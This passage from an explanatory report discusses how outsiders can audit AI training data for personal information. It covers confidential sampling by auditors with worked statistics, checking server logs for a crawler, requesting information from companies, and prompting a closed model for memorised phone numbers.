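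A developer can also let outsiders check its training data without publishing all of it. It could require researchers to apply for access, as they must for the hazardous biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used, or run a search service that returns only counts. It could also let an auditor draw a random sample in confidence. If the auditor read 3,000 documents and found no personal details, the share of documents containing them would very probably be below one in 1,000. In a corpus with as many web documents as Olmo 3's, that could still be about 3 million documents. Audits of bias are harder to arrange, because Article 4a restricts the sharing of special-category data.

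### Checking a closed model from outside

Northfield School could search its server logs for GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI names in its EU summary. A visit would show that OpenAI had fetched the page, but not that OpenAI kept it after filtering. Even without a visit, the page could be in the training data, because OpenAI also uses Common Crawl and data from other companies.

Dr Keller could ask the company directly. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that researchers sent such requests to OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and others. The replies gave little information, and none addressed the request for training data.

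The remaining option is to test the model itself. Statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data usually need token probabilities, which companies often hide, so outsiders mostly have to prompt the model and look for memorised details. If the model produces a phone number it could hardly have guessed, that is good evidence that the number was in the data, but failing to produce one is very weak evidence that it wasn't. If a closed model reproduced phone numbers as rarely as the largest model in Luo and colleagues' verbatim test (0.2%), a tester who tried 100 numbers from its corpus would find none 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82% of the time, even though the developer had removed nothing. Reducing that to 5% would take about 1,500 numbers, each with its original surrounding text. If the company has trained the model not to give out phone numbers, the test may measure only how well it refuses.
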